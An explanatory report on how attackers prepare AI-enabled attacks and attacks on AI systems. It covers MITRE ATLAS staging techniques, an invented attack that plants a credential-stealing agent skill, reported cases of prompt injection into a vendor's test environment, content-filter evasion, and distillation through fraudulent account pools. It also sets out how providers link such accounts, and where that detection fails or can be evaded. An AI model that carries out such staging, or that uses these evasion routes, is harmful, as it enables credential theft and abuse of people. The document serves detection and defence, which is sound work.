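# How attackers prepare AI-enabled attacks and attacks on AI systems, and how defenders detect the preparation

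## What staging is and who can see it

Staging is the part of a cyberattack in which the attacker puts tools, payloads (the files or text that do the damage) or other resources in place before using them against a target. It is part of a longer preparatory phase that security analysts call resource development, in which the attacker creates, buys or steals the accounts, infrastructure and tools that an operation needs. Attackers were renting servers and storing malware on them long before language models were available, but AI has given them new things to acquire, such as access to a capable model, and new places to leave a payload, such as a public library of AI models or a web page that someone's AI assistant will read.

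Defenders care about staging because an attacker who has a running server and an uploaded malicious file, but no victim yet, can still be stopped before anyone gets hurt. The eventual victim has the most reason to look for this preparation but usually can't see it.

### An invented attack

Suppose that a criminal group wants the customer records of a freight company. Both are fictitious, but the steps have counterparts in real cases.

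In the first two weeks, the group acquires access and infrastructure. It finds an API key that a programmer at an unrelated software firm left in public code. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service at its owner's expense, so the group can run a commercial AI model and the firm will be billed. The group also buys a session token from a criminal broker. A session token is a temporary secret showing that a user has already logged in, and anyone who presents it gets in as that user without a password and often without the second login check. This token belongs to a developer with a good record on a site where people share add-ons for AI agents. Finally, the group rents two servers, registers a domain and signs up with a proxy service, an intermediary that forwards requests so that the model provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) does not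 see who sent them.

In week three it builds and obtains tools. It writes, with the model's help, a program that copies saved passwords and session tokens off a computer, and it downloads well-known free software for controlling compromised machines. Then it writes an agent skill, a package of instructions and code that gives an AI agent a new ability. This skill fills in customs forms, but it also secretly fetches and runs the password-copying program.

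In week four, the group puts the password program on one rented server and makes the other its command-and-control server, through which it will direct compromised machines and collect what they send back. It uploads the skill to the sharing site under the hijacked developer's name. These steps are the staging itself, and the freight company has still had no contact with the group.

First use comes in week six, when a clerk at the freight company asks an AI agent to deal with a customs form and the agent installs the skill. The program runs and sends the clerk's session tokens to the command-and-control server, and the group uses them to log in to the customer database as the clerk.

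Once the company's investigators have worked this out, they can publish indicators, which are specific traces of the attacker such as the servers' addresses, the domain, and the hash of the password program (a short code computed from the file's contents). Other companies can search their own records for these traces. However, indicators generally become available only after someone has been harmed, and the group can rent a new server the same day.

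The theft came two weeks after the upload, so anyone who spotted the skill on the day it appeared would have had two weeks to act. Anyone who noticed the odd use of the stolen API key in week three would have had about three weeks.

### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and both at once

The invented group used one AI model to write code and turned another company's AI agent against its owner. These are two different kinds of attack. In an attack carried out with AI, a model does some of the attacker's work, and the target can be any account or computer system. In an attack on an AI system, the attacker subverts the model, its data or the agent built around it, and may not need AI to do so. For example, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, lists laser pointers and patterned T-shirts among the equipment for disrupting machine vision.

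Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by an espionage group whose profile fits public reporting on the Russian hackers of Midnight Blizzard. The group sought government mail and drone technology, and it used AI agents for much of its preparation. The agents researched and registered domains, configured the servers that sent phishing emails, and checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until no product flagged it. The group then staged the malware on disposable servers.

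Another actor in the same set of cases did both. This Russian-speaking criminal had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial platforms. Anthropic reports that the actor injected malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which exposed the API keys it held for several model providers. The actor promptly used those keys for further attacks on the same vendor and on unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it failed. Stealing the keys was both an intrusion against the vendor and preparation for attacks on later targets.

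Storm-2139 sold illicit access to Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. MITRE breaks the operation into nine steps. The group built a tool for unauthorised use of AI services, acquired infrastructure, and set up a proxy service through which paying customers could reach the models. Those three steps count as resource development. The group then logged in with credentials that legitimate customers had left exposed in public, and got around the content filters. Its own customers used this access to generate abusive images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The operation was therefore both an attack on an AI system's filters and an AI-enabled attack on the people depicted. MITRE files the use of the exposed credentials under "Initial Access", meaning the break-in. That is correct for the account owners, but for the people depicted, the login was still preparation.

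The distinction matters to defenders mainly because it changes who can notice the preparation. A model provider may notice someone using its model to write malware, but it cannot notice a poisoned dataset that someone prepared by hand and uploaded elsewhere.

### The two MITRE catalogues

Most analysts describe attackers' behaviour using terms from two catalogues published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally, and ATLAS covers attacks on systems that use AI. Both sort behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a given point, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims.

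ATT&CK and ATLAS increasingly overlap. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for April count 15 tactics and 222 techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks, and the *Updates* (2026) for October add AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to that part. ATLAS has entries for deepfakes and for attackers' use of generative AI. ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases, so two analysts with copies a few months apart may use different names for the same behaviour. The definitions and ratings here come from the July 2026 data file.

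MITRE ATT&CK's *Stage Capabilities* (T1608, 2021) defines staging as uploading, installing or otherwise setting up capabilities that an attacker can use during targeting. The attacker may have written or obtained these capabilities, and may put them on rented or compromised servers or on web services such as GitHub and Pastebin, where anyone can post code or text. In the example on record, the espionage group Mustang Panda used servers under its control to validate tracking pixels, the invisible images that show when someone has opened a phishing email.

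The ATLAS counterpart, AML.T0079, has the same name and nearly the same opening sentences, but MITRE adds places and payloads related to AI. The places include model registries such as Hugging Face, where people publish models for others to download, and container registries, which hold ready-to-run software packages. The payloads include poisoned datasets, malicious models and prompt injections, which are text written to make a language model act against its instructions. Attackers may use a real company's name or a close misspelling of it, or register a name that language models tend to make up.

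The data file gives an ATT&CK cross-reference for many techniques, including Acquire Infrastructure and Establish Accounts, but not for AML.T0079. A script that uses these references to join the two catalogues will therefore fail to link AML.T0079 to the ATT&CK entry of the same name.

AML.T0079 belongs to the tactic Resource Development (AML.TA0003), which covers creating, buying, compromising or stealing resources to support an operation. MITRE places it second in the sequence of 16 ATLAS tactics, right after reconnaissance. A separate tactic has the confusingly similar name AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001) and comes thirteenth. There the attacker uses knowledge of the target system, and access to it, to tailor the attack to a particular model. Practising on a substitute model is the standard example. (ATLAS calls the substitute a "proxy model", which has nothing to do with a proxy service.)

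Each technique also carries a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, which is an authorised mock attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means that a real attacker has used it in a real incident. The sixteen top-level techniques under the two tactics are these:

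| Technique | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource Development** | | |
| AML.T0002 Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Collects public models, datasets or agent settings, preferably ones the target uses | Realized |
| AML.T0008 Acquire Infrastructure | Buys or rents servers, domains, devices or resold model access | Realized |
| AML.T0016 Obtain Capabilities | Finds existing attack software or a generative model | Realized |
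| AML.T0017 Develop Capabilities | Builds its own tools | Realized |
| AML.T0021 Establish Accounts | Opens accounts, sometimes in the victim's name | Realized |
| AML.T0060 Publish Hallucinated Entities | Registers a package, site or address that a language model has made up | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting | Writes prompts to get past a model's defences | Realized |
| AML.T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes text for an AI system to look up later | Demonstrated |
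| AML.T0079 Stage Capabilities | Puts tools and payloads in place | Realized |
| AML.T0115 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Publishes harmful datasets, models or agent tools | Realized |
| **AI Attack Staging** | | |
| AML.T0005 Create Proxy AI Model | Trains or downloads a substitute for the target model | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | Alters a model or the files bundled with it | Realized |
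| AML.T0042 Verify Attack | Tests the attack before using it | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | Makes inputs that the model will misread | Realized |
| AML.T0088 Generate Deepfakes | Makes synthetic media | Realized |
| AML.T0102 Generate Malicious Commands | Has a language model write commands during an attack | Realized |

Twelve of the sixteen are rated Realized, so attackers do use them, but the rating gives little indication of how often. A technique's rating can also differ from those of its sub-techniques. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts is Realized because of models and agent tools, while its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. Some ratings are odd. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as only Feasible, even though the entry cites several reported frauds, one of which allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may reason that such frauds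 deceive a person and not an AI system, but then it is hard to see why Generate Malicious Commands is Realized, since the case cited there is malware from the hacking group APT28 that used a language model as a helper.

The AI Attack Staging tactic needs similar care because it covers more than its definition suggests. It includes deepfakes and machine-written commands, which need not involve tailoring an attack to a target model. In the Storm-2139 case, MITRE lists customers creating abusive images under this tactic, as the seventh of nine steps, although the harm was already happening by then. An analyst who counts AI Attack Staging entries to measure how much preparation defenders have found will therefore include some finished attacks.

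### Why the target sees so little

MITRE ATT&CK lists only one mitigation for T1608, a placeholder that covers the whole pre-attack phase. MITRE notes there that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because attackers carry it out "outside of the scope of enterprise defenses and controls". For example, a firewall at the freight company would not have affected what the group did in week four.

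MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Stage Capabilities* (2025) offers one detection method and one source of data, the content that servers return to internet-wide scans. Scanning may uncover staged capabilities if somebody has previously identified the infrastructure, or patterns in the malware, tools, certificates or web content. New tools on a new server do not meet this condition. MITRE expects much of the activity to happen where the target cannot see it, and suggests that defenders concentrate on neighbouring stages, such as the initial break-in. This is sensible advice for a company defending its own network, but following it means giving up on detecting the preparation and trying to catch the attack instead.

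There is even less for the AI version of the technique. D3FEND, another MITRE catalogue, links attack techniques to the digital objects they touch, and links those objects to possible defences. Its page for AML.T0079, *Stage Capabilities*, lists no such objects and includes an invitation to contribute.

Some preparation against AI systems is also harder to see than ordinary staging, because it needs no contact with anybody. MITRE notes that attackers can do some AI Attack Staging offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. Testing an attack may take a handful of queries, or none if the attacker has a copy of the model. Hardware that attackers own is hard to trace. Commercial resellers of model access mix traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to pick out.

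### The observers

These warnings all concern what the target can do. Other parties are better placed to see the preparation, because the attacker has to rent from them, upload to them or ask them for something. The table gives the earliest point at which each could notice, though they generally notice later.

| Observer | What it sees | How early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Accounts, payments, prompts and the model's answers | During planning and tool-building | Work on another provider's model or on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run privately); the person behind a proxy service; what happens to the output |
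| Cloud host | Who rents a server, how they pay, how much traffic it carries | From the day of rental | The purpose of the server; preparation on the attacker's own hardware or with a rival host |
| Package or model registry | The uploaded file, the uploader's account and history, the number of downloads | From the upload | Harmless versions that turn malicious in a later update; tools that run on the attacker's own server |
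| Internet scanner (a service that contacts public addresses and records the replies) | Servers that answer, with their certificates, software and web content | Once the server is online | Servers with no known pattern; traffic that hides behind a large cloud's shared addresses |
| Watcher of criminal markets | Offers of stolen API keys, session tokens and accounts | Between the theft and the sale | Private deals; thieves who use what they steal; the buyer's plans |
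| Target organisation | Probing, phishing, queries to its own models, downloads from its own sites | Usually at first use or shortly before | Nearly everything earlier |

In the invented attack, a market watcher might have seen the developer's session token for sale in the first two weeks, but with no sign that a freight company would be harmed as a result. The cloud host had two new customers' servers among a great many others. The model provider had the best view in week three, when someone using a software firm's API key asked for help with a program that copies passwords. In week four the registry held the malicious skill, and a scanner could have recognised the control software because the group used a well-known program.

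Model providers have a new vantage point, which Anthropic describes in discussing influence operations, or covert campaigns to sway public opinion. A social media site usually sees such a campaign only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic may see it "while the operation is still being built", because the people behind it use Claude to choose targets and write the material. Anthropic says its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live", so it relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to learn what became of the content.

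An operation that is disrupted early may still have done much of its preparation. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency registered domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and used Claude to write and rewrite their articles. Anthropic counts this as an early disruption because the network had not yet built a real audience, but by then its domains were months old and it had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In another case, a Russian-run operation was supplying a radio station in the Central African Republic with daily material. Anthropic first learned of that network from outside researchers, and found that the operators had done most of their planning offline before they first prompted Claude. Both cases show that a provider can see preparation, but because they include only operations that Anthropic caught, they don't show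 what share of preparation it sees.

Criminal markets give a less complete view of staging. Anthropic describes groups whose sole business is stealing API keys and session tokens, which they sell through brokers to fraudulent resellers of AI access. Anyone monitoring these markets can find advertisements from this trade. But some attackers don't need to buy keys. The actor who robbed the AI vendor's testing environment switched to the stolen keys automatically, and a French-speaking hacktivist in the same set of cases built a scanner to collect exposed keys and ran a month-long campaign on them.

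The target can sometimes see part of the preparation. MITRE points out that when attackers download public models or datasets from the victim's own servers, the victim has some information about who downloaded them. The target may also be monitoring its model when an attacker queries it repeatedly to tune malicious inputs, and this approach takes more queries than working on a model to which the attacker has full access. An attacker who can get a good enough substitute model will practise on that instead, and those queries won't appear in the target's logs.

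## Finding networks of fraudulent accounts

A model provider can see how each of its customers registered, paid and used the service. Attackers know this, so many of them spread their work across hundreds or thousands of accounts and use each one so little that it looks like an ordinary customer's. To find these attackers, the provider has to work out which accounts the same attacker controls.

### Why attackers want so many

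Providers cap how much each account can use, so attackers open many accounts to get more volume. A ban also matters less to someone with 500 accounts than to someone with one. Spreading a project over many accounts helps to hide it, because each account's history contains only a fragment of the work. Repeated free trials also reduce the cost. Fraudulent accounts can also get around regional restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the company does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A laboratory in Beijing that wants to use Claude therefore needs an account that appears to belong to somebody else.

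Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two China-linked groups that sought this kind of access. Google calls them UNC6201 and UNC5673, where "UNC" marks activity it has not yet matched to a known group. It saw UNC6201 try to use a freely available script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly handles the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification. A provider might notice a run of subscriptions cancelled moments after they begin, but a single case is weak evidence because honest customers also cancel early to avoid a renewal charge.

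UNC5673 has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used public tools that let a group pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind one point of entry and share their cost. Each provider sees only the traffic to its own models. Google does not say how many accounts either group obtained.

### How pools and proxy services fit together

An account pool is a set of accounts that one operator controls and uses to spread out traffic and to replace any account a provider bans. Some attackers run their own pool, and others pay to use a proxy service's pool. The service's software picks an account for each customer's request and sends the request under that account's name, so the provider sees only the account holder's identity, which may be fake.

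Anthropic says that these services, also called "transfer stations", create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys. They spread the accounts across Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that offer its models, so no single ban shuts down a network. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI laboratories and unrelated customers.

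Because of this mixing, many people can be using a single account. Anthropic describes an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude's biology safeguards did not block the work, which had both a legitimate and a dangerous use. The account looked much more suspicious than the request. Somebody had opened it with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

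Some proxy services also save their customers' exchanges with a model and sell them as training data. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used exchanges bought this way. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, allegedly used a shell company to build its own proxy service. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges. That is plausible, but an ordinary reseller might offer the same models, since customers in China can get Chinese ones directly.

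### The distillation campaigns

The most detailed public figures on account networks come from a dispute about distillation, the training of a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is common and often legitimate. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google Cloud sells services for doing so. Providers object when competitors distil their models without permission, which Anthropic's and Google's terms forbid, and call this a "distillation attack".

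In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter, it told US senators about a larger campaign by people linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's totals as about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

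In September, Anthropic reported even higher figures: over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of this traffic came from members of the public who did not know their requests were going to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude but did not show them the results.

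For some periods, Anthropic reports both the number of exchanges and the number of accounts. The last column below gives the average number of exchanges per account per day, assuming every account was active throughout the period.

| Laboratory and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | about 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 26 |
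| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | more than 3,500 | 850 |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one 10-day period | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

Two of these rows cover only part of a company's activity. Zhipu's row counts only exchanges that passed through one part of its operation. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and if the 273 accounts carried all of them, each handled about 1,100 a day. Moonshot's row counts only customer requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period. If the same 5,380 accounts had carried all 23 million exchanges from May to July, each would have handled about 46 a day.

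The two sets of Alibaba figures are consistent only if the campaign sped up or Anthropic later found more of it. Subtracting 28.8 million from 151 million leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since the peak was nearly 3 million a day. The account totals are harder to reconcile. Anthropic describes two main pools but gives a size only for the first, nearly 5,000 accounts, so the 25,000 accounts in the June letter cannot be matched to them. The rise in DeepSeek's total since February is also ambiguous, because better detection would raise the count even if DeepSeek had changed nothing.

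Google has published much less. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February 2026 describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which tried to make Gemini write out reasoning that it normally only summarises. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time. Google doesn't say how many accounts were used, so the same calculation is impossible, and it doesn't say who was responsible. It says that such attempts came from private companies and researchers all over the world, so Chinese laboratories are not the only ones trying.

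These campaigns are limited evidence about early detection, because the providers found the accounts after they had begun doing what the providers object to, not while they were preparing. The closest case to early detection is MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. Neither provider says how many accounts it closed before the accounts made their first request.

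### How far to trust the attributions

The providers made these attributions themselves. Anthropic says it tied each February campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure features and sometimes observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and found that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

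If all this is right, the attributions are strong. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. The company also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it uses the February findings to argue for export restrictions on AI chips.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations use American models' output to train rival models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This independent evidence makes the general accusation more believable, but it does not establish who opened which accounts.

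The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic added SenseTime to the companies it accused three months later.

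The most pointed reply from inside a company concerned a different accusation. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model in developing K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the sarcastic reply of Moonshot's Randy Xia, who said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence. Xia's timing is a fair objection to a claim about Fable, but it does not answer Anthropic's September account, in which Moonshot relayed requests mostly to Opus models in exchanges going back to May.

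Chinese officials rejected the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after several US agencies made similar allegations in September, the commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic's report as distortion and smears, according to *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* from the Hong Kong finance channel Now財經.

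China's internet regulator is nevertheless investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator summoned all seven laboratories Anthropic had named, but that by 22 September it had not decided on a penalty and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly. The investigation suggests that the regulator thought the relaying claim worth checking, but does not confirm it.

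### Why a volume limit is not enough

The simplest defence is to flag any account that sends too many requests. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged one exchange roughly every 100 seconds, day and night:

3,000,000 exchanges ÷ 3,500 accounts ≈ 857 per account per day

Xiaomi's and Moonshot's accounts were far quieter:

400,000 exchanges ÷ (1,500 accounts × 20 days) ≈ 13 per account per day

300,000 exchanges ÷ (5,380 accounts × 10 days) ≈ 6 per account per day

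If the provider flagged accounts that send more than 200 requests a day, it would catch Alibaba's at their peak and probably Zhipu's, but Xiaomi's and Moonshot's would be far below the threshold. To catch Moonshot's average account, the provider would have to lower the threshold to five, which would also flag a great many ordinary customers. Even a threshold of 200 could flag legitimate customers, because a programmer's AI agent can send hundreds of requests while working on a single task.

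Usage varied around these averages. If only a fifth of Moonshot's accounts were active on a given day, the active ones averaged about 28 requests, and a few may have sent many more. A volume limit might therefore catch some of the network's accounts, but it would miss most of them.

Alibaba's operators could also have stayed under the limit. Anthropic had already reported 25,000 accounts in June, and three million exchanges spread over that many accounts comes to 120 each. Between April and June the average was only 26 per account. A volume limit makes a network more expensive to run because the operator needs more accounts, but whether that matters depends on how much the accounts cost.

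Reading the requests helps defenders detect some campaigns more than others. In February Anthropic described how variations of one prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, might arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A single copy looks harmless, but the repetition is conspicuous. Moonshot's relayed traffic would have been harder to recognise, because real people had written it to ask real questions. The same difficulty arises outside distillation. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, and Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Most of the studio's accounts came from Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

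### Linking the accounts

Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, and Google advises providers to analyse network data from the services that pool API access. Neither company publishes its method in enough detail to reproduce it, but the general approach is well known.

The provider first builds a graph in which each account is a point and a line connects any two accounts that share something, such as a payment card, a network address, a device, a registration time or an unusual feature of their requests. Several kinds of line would have connected DeepSeek's accounts in the February case, since Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

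Some lines mean much more than others. One way to weigh a shared feature is to ask how often two accounts in the same network share it, and divide that by how often two unrelated accounts do. The numbers here are invented:

| Shared feature | Two accounts in one network | Two unrelated accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Device settings | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
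| Network address | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |
| Template for requests | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Hour of registration | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |

Now suppose that the provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to one fraudulent network, and that it has already identified one member. Any other account picked at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging too. If the two share a network address, the odds improve a hundredfold, to 1 in 20, which is still poor. Add the same template for requests and they become 2.5 to 1 in favour. Add the same hour of registration and they reach 50 to 1, or a probability of about 98 per cent. None of the three links would have justified much suspicion alone. (In practice analysts often use the logarithms of the ratios, so that they can add the weights instead of multiplying them.)

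A provider of this size has about 50 trillion possible pairs of accounts, too many to compare. It can reduce the work by comparing only accounts that share something rare, or by starting from accounts it has already banned and looking for others linked to them. The relay account behind the virus research had such a link to banned accounts, because its operator used the banned farm's proxies.

Next the provider looks for clusters. The crudest method puts two accounts in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them, but one mistaken link can then join two unrelated groups. Better methods find groups of accounts with far more links to each other than to other accounts. An analyst then checks what the accounts in each cluster ask for, how they pay and whether there is an innocent explanation. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning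 them one at a time, so it can act against the whole operation.

### Where linking goes wrong

The accounts in a company's office can look just like those in a fraud ring. The staff share a network, a payment card and a model of laptop, work the same hours, and may all use an internal tool that sends requests in the same format. The calculation will correctly group these accounts together, because one organisation controls them. Common control is not an offence, so the analyst needs further evidence to show fraud, such as stolen cards, false names, resale or use from a blocked country.

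A university class is a harder case, because its members really are independent. If thirty students open accounts during one lesson and paste in the same exercise, each pair shares a network address, a registration hour and a template, and the calculation above gives them the same 98 per cent as the fraudsters. The mistake comes from multiplying the ratios as if the three links were separate evidence, when all three exist because the students were in the same room. A provider can correct for this by measuring how often features occur together among honest customers, if it has a reliable sample of them.

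Privacy tools create false links between accounts on a larger scale. If 10,000 customers of a virtual private network (VPN), which hides its users' own addresses, reach the provider from one shared address, they create almost 50 million pairs of linked accounts. Some privacy-minded browsers also deliberately make different people's devices look alike. The usual remedy is to give less weight to features that many accounts share, so a popular VPN address counts for almost nothing. But attackers who use the same VPN then also avoid being linked by that address.

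Careful operators avoid giving their accounts shared details that would link them. The first Alibaba pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. This weakens the email, payment and network links between accounts. Google has seen attackers turn to tools that keep each browser's identifying features separate, which weakens the device link. Moonshot's earlier campaign used several types of account, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as one operation. The timing and technical features of requests are probably harder to disguise, because the same software still has to send all of them.

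When attackers use a proxy service, the cluster of accounts that an analyst finds may belong to the service and not to any one customer. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To count each laboratory's exchanges, it had to sort the traffic within shared accounts, so sorting errors would affect the totals and the per-account averages even if it had identified every fraudulent account correctly. An account that sent six requests a day for Moonshot may have sent many more for other customers.

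Neither Anthropic nor Google, in describing these campaigns, says how often its methods link honest customers to a fraudulent network or how many fraudulent accounts they miss. In the invented example, a system that wrongly flagged just one honest account in a thousand would flag about 10,000 honest accounts, twice the size of the fraudulent network. Repeated successes against distillation suggest that linking accounts finds real networks, but they don't show how likely a customer is to be wrongly banned.

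### Identity checks

A provider can ask an account holder for proof of identity when it suspects fraud but cannot prove it. Anthropic's systems can do this when they detect signs of resale or of use from a country the company does not serve, and the company bans accounts that fail the check. In February it also said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited.

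Checks of this kind make each account more expensive, so they are most effective when each account carries little traffic, which is when a volume limit is least effective. Suppose that getting an account through the check costs a fraudster $20 and that the account then lasts ten days. At Alibaba's peak rate, the account would handle about 8,600 exchanges, and the check would add about a quarter of a cent to each. At Moonshot's rate, it would handle 56, at an extra 36 cents each, and the bill for all 5,380 accounts would be about $108,000. The obvious response is to send more traffic through fewer accounts, but a volume limit is more effective against those accounts, so the two measures work better together than either does alone.

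These checks also burden legitimate users. They have to give an AI company an identity document, and a programmer whose service depends on the model may have to wait while someone examines it. People without an accepted document may lose access. Some people use a VPN or a privacy browser because they don't want companies to know who they are, and these tools make them more likely to look suspicious. Students, security researchers and small firms face extra scrutiny because fraudsters have imitated them. Anthropic does not say how many honest customers it asks for identification, or how many fail the check or give up.

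Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the identity check. It also reduces the harm from linking accounts by mistake, since the thirty students would have to show identification but would not lose their accounts straight away. A determined organisation can still get round the check. A shell company may have genuine registration papers, and a hijacked account may belong to a customer who passed the check long ago. A laboratory that buys saved exchanges from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, does not need an account.

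## Detecting stolen AI keys and hijacked accounts

An attacker who steals an API key or session token doesn't need to make up a customer identity, so the model provider sees few of the signs that expose an account pool. But the account's owner can also look for the theft, and usually knows better than the provider how the account should be used.

### What the thief gains

Anthropic says that an attacker can sell a stolen AI credential or use it to run models at the owner's expense. That use is recorded under the owner's name, which helps hide the attacker.

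The theft is hard to detect mainly because the attacker's requests can look like the account owner's. When the invented group used a software firm's key, the provider's records would have shown a software firm asking for code, which is normal. Kirk (2026) adds in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack to its source when the attacker used a stolen AI account.

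An API key generally works until somebody revokes it, whereas a session token expires. Kirk's team at the identity company Okta examined data that criminals posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 computers infected with infostealers, programs that copy passwords, tokens and keys. The team found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys.

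The number of stolen AI keys may grow. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some infostealers now also collect the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text.

Some thieves trick users into handing over their access tokens. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a page run by a group that Google calls UNC6993. The page looked like a portal for joining a group of AI users, and it persuaded visitors to paste in data containing their access token from the real AI service.

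### How the trade grew

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the first known case. The attackers broke into a system running vulnerable web software, copied cloud credentials from it and tried to reach Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Their script could check credentials against ten AI services. To test a credential without running a real prompt, it sent a deliberately invalid request, and the error message showed whether the credential could use the model.

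Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, software that puts many accounts behind one point of entry, and concluded that the attackers meant to sell access. He estimated the most that a victim could lose in a day at the prices and limits of the time. (A token here is a small chunk of text, not a session token.)

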